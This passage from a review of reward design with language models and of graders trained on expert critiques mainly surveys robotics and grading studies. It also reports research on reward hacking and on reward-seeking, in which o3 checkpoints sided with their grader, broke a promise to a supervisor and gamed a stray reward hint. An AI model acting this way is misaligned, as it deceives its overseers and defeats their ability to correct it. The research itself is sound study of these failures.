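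Those tests compared the results with objectives the researchers had set. In a pilot study, Kwon and colleagues also tested how well the results matched what people wanted. Ten participants each chose a negotiating style, labelled three examples and explained the labels. They rated the resulting negotiator 3.72 out of 5 for its match with their style, and one trained on the reversed labels 1.56. The difference is large, but a negotiator trained to do the opposite is a weak baseline.

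Once a reward exists as code, training no longer needs a language model to judge every episode, and an engineer can see what each term does. *Eureka* gave GPT-4 the source code of the simulated environment and had it propose 16 reward functions per round. The system trained a policy on each one that ran and scored the policies with a fixed formula, the fitness function. GPT-4 then revised the best reward function using statistics from that function's training run. The final rewards beat those written by human researchers on 83% of 29 tasks, as measured by the fitness function. *Eureka* could also take comments from people, but the main comparison did not use human judgments of the robots' movements.

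One of its published examples is a reward for a robot hand that turns an object. GPT-4 made the rotation term steeper, replaced a raw distance with a term that is 1 when a fingertip touches the object and falls towards 0 as it moves away, and added an "angular velocity penalty." The penalty starts at a speed of 0.5 and equals exp(−5 × (speed − 0.5)). It is therefore largest just above the limit and over nine-tenths smaller at a speed of 1, so it barely discourages fast spinning. An expert who read only the names of the terms would think the reward discouraged fast spinning, and nothing in a search based only on the trained policy's fitness would prompt a correction to the formula.

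*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used people's comments to revise the reward code. After each round of training, a person saw a video of the policy and its learning curve, but not the code, and wrote down what was wrong. The comment went into the prompt for the next version of the reward. When a four-legged robot told to lie down did so the wrong way up, the user wrote that its torso "should be top down, not bottom up." GPT-4 rewrote the reward, and the robot lay the right way up under the next policy.

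On a harder task, stacking one cube on another, two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100%. GPT-4's first attempts were better, and comments improved them more, when it started with an expert-written reward for a different task as an example.

The robot that lay down correctly did what the person wanted, but it is a single case, and the stacking result is a fixed task score. Xie and colleagues wrote the comments in both experiments, and they knew much better than a nurse would what kind of comment helps improve a reward function. For example, they drew on engineering knowledge when they suggested replacing "clean up the desk" with the steps of picking up the items and putting them in a drawer, because a policy learns those steps more easily.

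Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, took the person out again. In their system, CARD, a program reports training curves and details of good and bad runs to the language model. Before spending time on training, it also checks each revised reward against stored runs. A reward passes if

lowest average reward per step of any successful run > highest average reward per step of any failed run

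In practice, the system accepts a reward that gets at least 80% of these comparisons right. It averages the reward over each run because failed runs tend to last longer and would otherwise collect more. On 10 of 12 robot-arm tasks, CARD's policies matched or beat the task success of policies trained on rewards written by human experts.

CARD's check can't distinguish between two runs that both succeed. Xie and colleagues mention a robot that can open a cabinet by its handle or by the edge of its door. People would prefer the handle, which is less likely to damage the furniture, but CARD would count both as successes. A third round of revision also made performance considerably worse on two tasks, and Sun and colleagues suspect that the language model had made "unwanted changes" to a reward that was already good.

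### An agent and an engineer tune the same reward

*Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games* (Afonso, Leite and colleagues, 2025) compared an agent, OpenAI's model o3, with the person it would replace, a human expert in reward design who does what an engineer does in the clinic. Both were given the same job, to get a car to drive around a racetrack as fast as possible without leaving it. They could change only the weights of the reward's four fixed terms, which were for speed, leaving the road, following the track and keeping to one side of it.

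After each round, the car drove 50 test episodes with each of five random seeds, the numbers that determine chance events in a run. The model and the engineer didn't see the car drive, but worked from the same kind of text summary, which listed completion rates, speeds and all earlier weights. Each made a first guess and then five revisions.

| Round | Laps completed with o3's weights | Laps completed with the engineer's weights | Engineer's off-road penalty |
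|---|---|---|---|
| First guess | 12.4% | 0.0% | 1 |
| 1 | 73.6% | 13.6% | 1 |
| 2 | 62.0% | 66.0% | 10 |
| 3 | 72.4% | 86.8% | 20 |
| 4 | 76.8% | 93.6% | 50 |
| 5 | 80.4% | 26.0% | 100 |

The engineer's first car ran out of time in 94% of its episodes. Rewarding it for following the track got it moving, and a higher off-road penalty kept it on the road until the last round, when the penalty doubled and the results got much worse. The car then completed an average of 13 laps out of 50, with a standard deviation of 21.68 across the seeds. Only one set of results fits those figures: 50 laps with one seed, 15 with another and none with the other three. The same weights could therefore give a perfect result or a complete failure, which is hard to see from averages alone.

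The engineer's best version completed 93.6% of laps, against 80.4% for o3's best, at almost the same pace, so a studio that kept the best version would choose the engineer's. If the studio always used the latest version instead, it would do much better with o3, which changed its weights in smaller steps. The study had only one engineer and one series of rounds each, so it can't show how either would usually perform.

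It is also weak evidence about how well an agent can understand an expert. Success was a fixed score for completing laps, and the request was a single clear sentence that never changed. The engineer could not watch the car or question the game's designer. The prompt also required a weight of zero for anything the request did not mention. At the clinic, that rule would have removed urgency from the reward the first time the nurse complained about waiting without mentioning urgency.

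### Searching for a higher score

Many later systems search more efficiently but still optimize for a higher task score. *RF-Agent* (2026), which explores revisions as branches of a tree, prompts the language model for a new reward that "should have a higher task score."

*MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is designed to avoid losing good parts of a reward when a language model rewrites the whole program. The system stores each term as a module with a name, a description in words and its own code. The language model can add, delete, modify or rewrite modules, using training statistics but no comments from people. If every new version falls too far below the best earlier result, the system goes back to the previous modules and records the failure.

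Liu and colleagues tested MLREF on 17 simulated robot tasks, each with a fixed score. Its average score was 25.2% above the best competing system on seven locomotion tasks and 6.6% above it on ten manipulation tasks, though it came first on only four of the seven and two of the ten. It scored 0.997 at opening a cabinet, where the next best system scored 0.701. On a task with a robot hand, it came last with 11.75, against 17.11 for *Eureka*. When the researchers removed parts of MLREF, the reduced system often chose rewards that did well during the search but worse in the final test, so a search can overfit even the score it is meant to raise.

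Named modules would suit an expert's comments. If the clinic's two-day penalty were one module, the nurse could have it removed without affecting anything else. But MLREF sets weights partly by how closely each module's reward rises and falls with the task score during training. A module that makes a robot use the cabinet's handle may not raise a score that counts open doors, so the system would tend to give it little weight or leave it out. The rollback could cause a similar problem, because the system undoes any change that lowers the task score by more than the permitted margin, even if the expert asked for it.

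*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) presents LEARN-Opt, a system that reads a description of the robot and its task, then writes both reward functions and metrics for success. Three evaluators, each with its own metric, vote on the best reward function.

Cardenoso and Caarls checked the results with fixed measures such as forward speed. On all five tasks, the ten runs did worse on average than the simulator's standard reward. The best of the ten beat the standard reward at balancing a pole, making a four-legged robot run and opening a cabinet. But finding the best run required the fixed measures, which the system was supposed to make unnecessary. The system used a small, cheap model. A stronger one might give steadier results, but it would still judge success by its own reading of the task description.

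### Feedback from watching the robot

Training statistics miss things that a person would notice at a glance. Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026), in *ROOT*, give the example of a robot dog that should trot but pulls itself along with its front legs and drags its hind legs. It can still earn a high reward for moving forward. They call the difference between what the user wanted and what the policy does the behavioural gap:

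Δ(r) = average of d(τ, T) over the runs τ of a policy trained on reward r

Here d(τ, T) is how far a run is from what the user meant by task T. Only a person can supply d, so ROOT never measures it while searching. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stands in for the expert, watching videos of each policy and describing what is wrong. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 then reads the descriptions along with records of earlier rewards. In three separate roles, it proposes a change, criticises the proposal, and decides which earlier reward to revise and how.

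The seven tasks included a trot, a canter, a spider's creep and a crab's sideways crawl. Three other video models rated ROOT's policies 4.14 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.56 for the best of five earlier systems. ROOT also ranked first or second on every task in measurements from the simulator, such as which feet touched the ground together. For three of the tasks, people compared pairs of videos and chose the one closer to the description. Excluding comparisons in which they saw no clear difference, they chose ROOT's video 51% to 63% of the time, depending on the task. The paper doesn't report the number of raters.

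Only the last result measures what people thought, and it is the weakest, since 51% is about chance. The measures also conflicted. The video models gave a competing system 3.94 out of 5 for its trot, but its simulator score, which multiplies survival, speed, coordination and smoothness, was 0.0%. On the crab and spider tasks, people preferred ROOT's movements even though another system matched the required foot pattern better. Neither the video models nor the foot sensors were a reliable substitute for asking people.

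Keeping a record of past attempts helped ROOT a great deal. On three tasks, its average simulator score fell from 51% to 11% when the agent could not look back at earlier experiments, and to 2% when it also lost the video descriptions. Sadikoglu and colleagues did not test removing the descriptions alone, so it is unclear how much they add when the agent has a full history.

*CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026) describes another reward that a policy can satisfy in the wrong way. A robot arm has to drive in a nail with a hammer. A reward based mostly on the nail's position gives the highest completion rate, so a search that optimizes for completion will select it, and the arm may then hit the nail with the hammer's handle. A policy trained on the benchmark's own all-or-nothing reward had a success rate of 60.7%, which Ni and colleagues attribute to striking with the handle.

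CoRe therefore chooses reward code by how well it predicts preferences. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash compares pairs of short videos and picks the better one in each. Every candidate reward function scores the same pairs, and CoRe keeps the one that matches Gemini's choices most often. (Muslimani's trajectory alignment coefficient makes a similar comparison with a person's own rankings.) CoRe then adds this function's reward to a second one, from a neural network trained on Gemini's preferences. The network is meant to capture what the code misses but, like any learned grader, it can be over-optimised.

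CoRe averaged a 99.0% success rate on seven simulated robot-arm tasks. Eureka averaged 75.5%, and Text2Reward, with comments written by one of CoRe's authors, averaged 74.2%. CoRe also had the second reward, so the gap does not show that Gemini's preferences are more useful than a person's comments. In twenty attempts at the hammer task with a real arm, CoRe succeeded 80% of the time and the best other system 35%.

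Gemini's preferences were right for 51.5% of the video pairs and wrong for 15.0%, and it had no preference for the remaining 33.5%. A preference counted as right if it favored the video in which more of the task was complete, but the arm can also complete the task by hitting the nail with the hammer's handle. The success rates have the same weakness, since handle strikes evidently counted towards the 60.7%. CoRe may well have taught the arm to use the hammer's head, but its 98.0% success rate on the simulated task doesn't show whether it did. Someone would have to watch the videos to check how the arm hit the nail.

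## Training experiments: graders taught by written critiques

Anyone watching the hammer videos can at least see whether the nail went in, but a short story or a research plan has no such fact to check, so someone who knows the field has to judge it. Reinforcement learning needs a great many such judgements. When Ye and Benton trained models directly on an expert's scores, the best results took on the order of 100,000 graded outputs. At ten minutes each, a human expert working full time would need about eight years to grade that many.

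A proxy grader can give most of the scores instead, but the trained model may over-optimise for them. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained on ordinary language-model graders scored higher and higher with those graders, while their scores from a better judge began to fall.

### Training in rounds

With a grader that works from a prompt, a round of Ye and Benton's method goes roughly like this:

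1. The target model produces a batch of outputs, and the expert critiques and scores some of them.
2. The critiques go into 10 or 20 candidate grading prompts. The three that agree best with the expert's scores together become the grader.
3. The target model trains on the grader's scores for 50 steps.
4. The expert scores about 100 new outputs. If the average has held up, training continues from step 3. If it has clearly fallen, a new round begins with new critiques.

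The critiques have to be new because the model's faults change during training. Suppose an expert complains that a model's stories are flat, and the grader learns to reward vivid images. After a few hundred steps, every sentence may contain a metaphor. The early critiques don't cover this problem because none of the early stories had it.

One of Ye and Benton's experiments supports this reasoning. They retrained the story-writing model from scratch with each of the graders from successive rounds. All the graders agreed with the expert about equally well on the untrained model's stories. But the first-round grader, which had learned only from critiques of those stories, could not train the model to its best performance, while the second- and third-round graders could.

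With prompt-based graders, the checks in step 4 and the choice between candidate prompts used most of the expert's samples. Skipping the checks is risky, though, because Ye and Benton found it hard to reverse over-optimisation once it had happened.

### Two tests with a model as the expert

In these experiments, a stronger language model wrote all the critiques in place of a human expert, and the grader was built from the same model that was being trained. In the first test, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote 1,000-word stories on topics given in a few words, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 critiqued them and scored them out of 100. In the second, Claude Haiku 4.5 read proposals for AI safety research and planned the best first experiment for each, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert.

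Ye and Benton report results as the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (score reached − starting score) ÷ (best score − starting score)

The expert gave all three scores, on topics or proposals kept out of training. The best score is the one the target model reached when it trained directly on the expert's scores. It was 39 points above the starting score for stories and 18 points above it for research plans. A PGR of 80% for stories therefore means a gain of about 31 points.

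| Method | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Grader with the expert's instructions but no critiques | 8% | 39% |
| Critiques used to rewrite the target model's prompt, without training it | 0% | 25% |
| Rubric in the grader's prompt | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Grader fine-tuned on fewer critiques | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
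| Grader fine-tuned on more critiques | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

A rubric is a list of criteria with instructions for scoring each one. Here the expert model wrote the rubric after comparing its own gradings of ten outputs with the grader's. Rubrics helped with stories, but nearly all the improvement came in the first round. With a rubric, Haiku 4.5 did no better than a grader that had never seen a critique. Ye and Benton suggest that a more capable model gains less from explicit guidance on how to grade.

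Putting whole examples of the expert's gradings into a single prompt worked worse than rubrics. Using separate examples for each story topic recovered about 35%, but the same approach didn't help with research plans. Ye and Benton also tried asking for critiques of the outputs that the grader was least sure about, or scored most differently from the expert. Neither method was better than choosing outputs at random, so an agent may gain little from carefully choosing what to show an expert.

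Fine-tuning clearly worked best, but it needs a lot of feedback. Training the story grader on only a few critiques lowered its agreement with the expert. Even the smallest successful version used 3,000 gradings at the start and 1,500 more in each later round. At ten minutes each, the first 3,000 would take a person 500 hours. These numbers are far below 100,000 gradings, but a nurse who makes a few comments a week would never supply enough.

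A model is also an easier expert to learn from than most people. Claude's scores for the same story varied by 4 or 5 points, but its instructions stayed fixed, it didn't tire, and it didn't revise its criteria as the practitioners in Shankar's study did. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice. Their results show that a grader can keep up with a stable judge over several rounds, but not whether it could keep up with a person.

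### What the words added

To test whether written critiques mattered, Ye and Benton trained one story grader to predict the expert's scores, leaving out the critiques. In every round, the target model over-optimised against this grader within 200 steps. New scores restored the grader's agreement with the expert each time, but the agreement soon collapsed again.

They then kept the critiques and left out the scores. The grader saw a story with the expert's critique and wrote its own assessment and score. The researchers discarded any assessment that mentioned the critique and trained the grader to produce the remaining ones from the story alone. This closed about 80% of the gap, as much as training on the same number of full grading records. The score-only grader did worse, although it started with over six times as many gradings.

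A likely reason is that a score doesn't show which features earned it. If the best stories in a batch are also the longest, a grader trained only on scores may learn to reward length. A critique that praises the ending makes this mistake less likely. However, the score-only grader also produced a number directly, whereas the others wrote an assessment first, which may explain some of their robustness.

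The result is still encouraging for conversational feedback, because experts rarely give marks out of 100 and it seems a grader can learn without them.

### Why agreement is not enough

Ye and Benton use a measure called advantage correlation to estimate in advance whether a grader is good, which could save a lot of training. An output's advantage is its score minus the average score of the outputs written for the same prompt. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely.

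Let π(y) be the probability that the target model writes output y, and E(y) the score the expert would give it. The expert's average score is the sum of π(y) × E(y) over all outputs. A small training step changes each probability by roughly

Δπ(y) ≈ η × π(y) × A_grader(y)

where η is the size of the step and A_grader is the advantage according to the grader. The expert's average score therefore changes by the sum of Δπ(y) × E(y), which is η times the average of A_grader(y) × E(y). The grader's advantages average zero, so subtracting the expert's average from every E(y) makes no difference, and

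change in the expert's score ≈ η × average of (A_grader × A_expert)

If the grader and the expert tend to score the same outputs highly, the average is positive and the expert's score should rise. Dividing the average by the standard deviations of the two advantages gives a correlation between −1 and 1. The advantage correlation is the average of these correlations over many prompts.

Suppose the clinic also has a model that drafts replies to patients. It writes four drafts of one reply, each equally likely, and the grader and the nurse score them out of 10.

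| Draft | Grader's score | Grader's advantage | Nurse's score | Nurse's advantage | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 | 5 | −1 | −3 |
| B | 6 | 1 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 4 | −1 | 7 | 1 | −1 |
| D | 2 | −3 | 3 | −3 | 9 |

The products average 2, and the correlation is 0.4. A step with η = 0.1 changes the probabilities from 25% each to 32.5%, 27.5%, 22.5% and 17.5%, which raises the nurse's average score from 6 to 6.2. But if training continues, the model ends up writing only draft A, which the grader scores highest, and the nurse's average falls to 5. The correlation was positive mainly because the nurse and the grader both gave draft D a low score, and that agreement stops being useful once the model no longer writes drafts like D.

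Another problem is that during real training the model starts to write things that were not in the original sample. The formula also treats each output's probability as separately adjustable, although all the probabilities depend on the same parameters. An expert's score can also drop much faster than it rises, for instance when outputs suddenly become incoherent or far too long. Ye and Benton found that estimates of this kind nearly always predicted an improvement, even while the expert's score was falling.

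They still found the correlation useful for choosing between graders made in the same way, and for noticing when a grader's scores were drifting away from the expert's. But measuring it precisely takes about 1,000 expert scores, so it is not an easy substitute for asking the expert.

### Rubrics from people's explanations

In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, a study from the investment company Vanguard, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to rewrite questions as search queries. Human experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades. The researchers condensed the explanations into four criteria, such as whether a rewrite kept the important names and numbers. Before training, they checked scores based on these criteria against the experts' grades. The reward combined these scores with a measure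 of whether the search found the answer.

The rubric helped partly because it can give different scores to different failed attempts. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a question, each with a 10% chance of success. All eight fail with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%. If the reward is 1 or 0, every advantage is then zero and the model learns nothing from them. In Bansal and colleagues' training runs, 44% of groups contained different rewards under the combined measure, compared with 6.5% under a yes-or-no reward.

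The trained model outperformed one trained with yes-or-no rewards by up to 6% and 6.7% on two measures of search quality. Both measure whether the search found the right passages for a public set of general questions. They do not measure whether the experts would have preferred the new rewrites.

*RLBFF* (2025) converts comments people had already written about models' answers into principles that an answer either meets or does not. Graders then learn to judge answers by one principle at a time. This makes a grader's decision easier to inspect, but it still requires a judgment about whether the answer meets the principle.

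Many rubrics fail at that decision. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical and scientific questions with either a weak or a strong grader applying the same rubrics. They then asked three frontier models whether the small model deserved credit on the criteria for which it had just begun to earn it. With the weak grader, the share of new credits that all three rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

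Both graders made the same kinds of mistakes. They gave full credit to answers that met only part of a criterion, credited claims that weren't in the answer, or accepted statements that were on topic but missed the point. *Judging the Judges* (2026) similarly found that changing the grader changed the trained model even when the rubric stayed the same. An expert who approves a rubric has therefore approved only part of the reward, because the reward also depends on how the grader applies the rubric.

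Even with the strong grader, the rubrics remained a problem. Frontier models preferred the trained model's answers when they followed the rubrics, but preferred the answers from before training when they judged without them. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Most of its gains came from criteria that reward an answer for including something.

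Rubrics built from experts' comments could easily have the same bias. A nurse will point out that a reply omits side effects, and this becomes a criterion. She is less likely to mention padding until it becomes a problem, which is another reason to collect new critiques during training.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to decide when to stop training without asking anyone. The target model writes answers with the rubric in view, and the researchers measure how likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. In all four training runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the three frontier models' scores. It shows when the model has stopped learning from the rubric, but not whether the rubric is wrong.

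### Training the target model on critiques

A grader turns a critique into a number before the target model learns from it, but several methods let the target model learn from the words as well. In Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, a model answers a question, receives a critique and tries again. Ordinary reinforcement learning on both attempts often taught the model to use critiques but did little to improve its first attempts, which matter because nobody supplies a critique in normal use.

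Their first solution, self-distillation, treats the second attempt as a lesson for the first. Training makes the improved answer more likely when the model sees only the question, in proportion to

reward of the second attempt − average reward of first attempts

If the critiques are so good that every second attempt succeeds, comparing each second attempt with the average of the second attempts gives zero, and the model learns nothing from the most helpful critiques. The other solution, feedback modelling, also trains the model to predict the critique its answer will receive.

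| Task | Before training | Rewards only | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles about liars and truth-tellers | 6% | 37% | 80% | 88% |
| Competition mathematics | 38% | 53% | 55% | 57% |
| Stories, out of 10 | 4.2 | 6.8 | 8.8 | 8.4 |

When Song and colleagues replaced each critique with a sentence saying only whether the answer was correct, self-distillation did worse on both the puzzles and the mathematics. A much larger model wrote the critiques. A language model also scored the stories, so those scores don't show what human readers would think.

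Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, applied a similar method to a more subjective job, imitating how people talk and behave. Their model, DITTO, averaged 0.726 over ten tasks, compared with 0.678 for the same model trained on scores alone. In simulated negotiations, score-only training made the model worse at keeping secrets. DITTO kept secrets better throughout training, as critiques could address secrecy even though the overall score did not target it directly. Critiques may also help models learn experts' minor concerns. A nurse's remark about a reply's tone would barely affect an overall score, but a model trained on her words could still learn from it.

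Both methods still need a reward for every attempt, and on subjective tasks a grader must supply it, so over-optimisation remains possible. Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Beyond Corrected Actions* by fine-tuning without rewards. Their target models act as customer-service agents for airlines and shops, or buy products in a simulated online store. A critic model reviews every step. For each bad step, the training example includes the mistake and a message that something went wrong, and the target model learns to write the critique followed by the right action.

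Across four models and two environments, this beat training on the corrected actions alone by an average of 8.4 percentage points. Training on critiques alone also beat training on corrections alone in all eight comparisons, by an average of 5.0 points. The models may have learned more from critiques because an explanation can apply to many situations, not just the one it was written for.

Zeng and colleagues then varied what they gave the critic. Normally it had detailed instructions about what counts as a mistake, along with facts hidden from the target model, including the correct actions and the criteria for success. Removing the hidden facts lowered performance by an average of 7.5 points, while replacing the detailed instructions with minimal ones lowered it by only about 2.7.

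So a critic's knowledge of the task mattered more than advice on how to criticise. This favours experts, who have the knowledge but usually no training in writing feedback for machines. An agent that generates thousands of training critiques from a few of the nurse's comments is more like the critic without the hidden facts, because it has to guess what she would want in each new case. More of her answers would probably help it more than better instructions.

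### Models that side with their grader

A grader may misjudge what the expert wants, but a target model may also learn to pursue the grader's approval for its own sake. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking and measures it by how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards.

It is hard to detect, because a reward-seeking model and one that does what its developers want behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore created disagreements. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles and memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded one style of programming and users preferred another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences were swapped. The measure is

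grader gap = how often the model uses a style when the grader wants it and users don't − how often it uses that style when users want it and the grader doesn't

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Other documents set the grader against OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law.

Højmark and colleagues applied this test to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour grew during the run, whichever party the grader was compared with. Gaps between the other parties changed much less, so the model had not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

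They then tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its programming task only by breaking the promise. After reading documents saying that the grader rewarded finished tasks while the leadership wanted honesty, a late version broke its promise 87% of the time. With the two preferences swapped, it did so 9% of the time. An early version broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time in the same two conditions. The late version already broke its promise at a rate near 87% before it read any documents, so the belief that honesty earned reward changed its behaviour. A test about falsifying reports showed a similar pattern.

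*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, includes a simple example that needed no invented documents. A late version of the model was asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of text indicated that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model returned 4.

Later versions might also have remembered the documents better, which would widen the gap. Højmark and colleagues examined this and several other explanations and concluded that none accounted for the result. The evidence that the gap grows during training comes from a single run and mostly from short programming tasks. But in a separate comparison, training a different model to cheat on coding tests raised its average gap from 33 to 86 percentage points.

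None of these models was trained with a grader built from an expert's comments, so applying the results to such graders is an inference. If the clinic's reply-writing model became reward-seeking, its replies would please the nurse as long as the grader's scores matched hers. When she corrected the grader, the replies would change accordingly, and she would reasonably conclude that the model had understood her. Regularly checking the grader against her own scores, as in Ye and Benton's method, would catch a bad grader but not a reward-seeking model. The reward-seeking would show only where the model could detect that the grader's scores differed from the nurse's, or where it predicted that its reply would not be graded.

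A more accurate grader would make such disagreements rarer without changing the model's goal. Højmark and colleagues propose measuring the grader gap during training, because a sudden rise could mean that the grader is rewarding something the model recognises as unintended. For the clinic, this would mean finding points where the nurse and the grader are known to differ and checking which one the model follows.

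## Studies with human participants

A language model that simulates an expert usually writes full and consistent critiques, whereas people type a few words, sometimes about the wrong thing, and may want something different an hour later. Several research groups have tested agents with real people, but in most of these studies the researchers still decided what participants should ask for.

### Adding, generalising and removing features

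FLEX, the system that *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* introduced, edits the list of features that a robot uses to judge its movements. In the main example, a robot is carrying a full cup of coffee and its owner says, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" The robot has no feature for the laptop, but it does keep track of a wooden bowl that the owner doesn't care about. FLEX asks a language model, GPT-4o, to make up to three changes:

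1. **Add.** The model judges whether the existing features already cover the remark. If they don't, it names a new one, such as distance to the laptop, and writes the code to compute it.
2. **Generalise.** The model states the purpose behind the remark and widens any feature that the purpose applies to. Distance to the laptop becomes distance to electronic devices, which also protects the owner's phone.
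3. **Remove.** The model goes through the features one by one and drops those that don't matter for the task, such as distance to the bowl.

The robot then learns the features' weights from demonstrations, which are recorded examples of good movements. The language model guesses which features best explain the remark instead of using Bayes' rule to calculate their probabilities.

This division of labour assumes that words show which features matter but not how much. If the owner says, "Stay even further away from the laptop," FLEX ignores the part about distance. Similarly, if the clinic's model already had a feature for waiting time, FLEX would add nothing in response to the nurse's first complaint, and the old messages would stay where they were until someone demonstrated a better list.

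Generalising also depends on a good guess. The simulator describes both the laptop and the phone as electronic and metal, so a rule about metal objects would fit the remark as well as one about electronics. Only common sense about coffee favours the electronics rule. The researchers acknowledge that relying on common sense works for widely held preferences but fails for personal or counterintuitive ones. This may be a serious problem for experts, because much of what they know would not occur to a layperson.

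FLEX's competitors in simulation were ALGAE, which can only add features, MFE, which starts with a long list and removes what seems irrelevant, and USF, which asks the language model to rewrite the whole list at once. The score is

normalised reward = (R − R_worst) ÷ (R_best − R_worst)

where R is the true reward of the robot's movement, and R_best and R_worst are the rewards of the best and worst possible movements. The researchers built seven scenarios in a small grid world, each of which needed different edits.

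| Edits needed | FLEX | ALGAE | MFE | USF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Generalise | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Remove | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Add and generalise | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Add and remove | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Remove and generalise | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| All three | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

USF used the same language model as FLEX, so breaking the edit into steps seems to explain the difference in their results. In 105 separate trials, the adding step went wrong 8.6% of the time, generalising 5.7% and removing 3.8%. If these errors are independent, about one correction in six contains at least one. FLEX's high scores suggest that many of these errors did little harm, at least in such a simple world.

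A longer version of the coffee example shows how good behaviour can hide a missing feature. At first the owner sees only the bowl, wrongly thinks it matters, and tells the robot to go near it. When a laptop appears, she tells the robot not to spill on it, and later she tells it to ignore the bowl. Then a phone appears in the same place as the laptop. The robot avoids both and she says, "Good," although the robot has no feature for phones. The missing feature becomes apparent only when the laptop is gone and the phone is still there.

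In simulated sequences of five such corrections, FLEX usually learned the true reward after one or two and kept it. The other systems got worse as they accumulated irrelevant features.

### Twelve people with an assigned preference

Twelve people from a university then corrected FLEX, ALGAE and MFE in a simulator. Five had little or no experience with robots. The robot's tasks were to carry coffee past electronics, a lit candle past flammable objects, and a bowling ball past fragile ones. In each of five stages, participants watched the robot's current movement and a goal movement, and typed a correction. Afterwards they rated each system from 1 to 7 on five qualities.

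FLEX had the highest average on all five. To see which differences might be due to chance, the researchers used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares each person's two ratings and tests whether the larger differences mostly favour one system. They then raised the p-values with Holm's correction, because running several tests makes a chance result more likely. A p-value below 0.05 counts as significant.

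| Quality | FLEX against ALGAE | FLEX against MFE |
|---|---|---|
| Performing the task | p = 0.035 | Not significant |
| Understanding the user's intent | p = 0.006 | p = 0.031 |
| Avoiding unintended changes | p = 0.047 | p = 0.074, not significant |
| Ease of use | Not significant | Not significant |
| Collaboration | Not significant | Not significant |

A nonsignificant result with twelve people is not very informative, but participants rated FLEX better than both competitors for understanding. The researchers also combined the participants' typed corrections with demonstrations experts had recorded on a real robot arm. FLEX recovered the true reward from these by the end of the sequence, so it could handle the way people actually phrase corrections.

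The researchers, however, set the true reward for each task, and participants only had to describe the difference between two movements on a screen. The study therefore tests how well FLEX learns an intent assigned to the speaker. The nurse has no ideal list to compare with the current one, and if she had, she could simply give it to the agent.

Studies in this area often assign participants an intent. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) gave participants four objectives, including keeping a mug upright and away from a laptop, and then asked them to choose between movements. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) had a robot arm name the feature it was unsure about before people demonstrated the task, and scored what the arm learned against a known reward.

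*Distill* (2026), a study of instructions for a hospital robot, assigned outcomes to one group of participants and let another group choose their own. The first group had to make sure that a patient got ibuprofen and a doctor got an X-ray file. The second group was in a more realistic position, closer to an expert's, but the researchers had no independent record of what those participants wanted. Assigning an intent gives researchers a right answer to compare with, so it helps for a study to include both kinds of group.

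### Judging behaviour against a written specification

Some requests depend on what has already happened. The nurse might want to finish all the prescription renewals before she starts on billing queries. A reward function that takes only the current list and the next message as input can't express this, because those inputs don't include the kind of message she answered last.

Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, had GPT-4o write reward functions at two levels. The first scores the choice of the next subtask, given the previous one, and the second scores how the agent carries a subtask out. In a simulated rescue mission, for example, the specification was to deliver all supplies of one type before switching to another, and to avoid hazardous zones while carrying them. In a simulated kitchen, it was to chop ingredients in a certain order. How the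 agent carried out each kitchen subtask was fixed in advance, so GPT-4o wrote only the first kind of reward there. For comparison, GPT-4o also wrote ordinary single reward functions, called flat rewards.

The judges were 30 non-experts recruited online, 15 for each task. They watched videos without knowing which method had produced them and rated from 1 to 5 how well the behaviour matched the written specification.

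| Specification | Average, hierarchical | Average, flat | Policies with a perfect score from every judge, hierarchical | The same, flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One type of supply at a time | 4.76 | 2.42 | 77% | 12.5% |
| Rescue mission overall | 4.64 | 3.46 | 54% | 12.5% |
| Chopping order | 4.47 | 1.70 | 71% | 10% |

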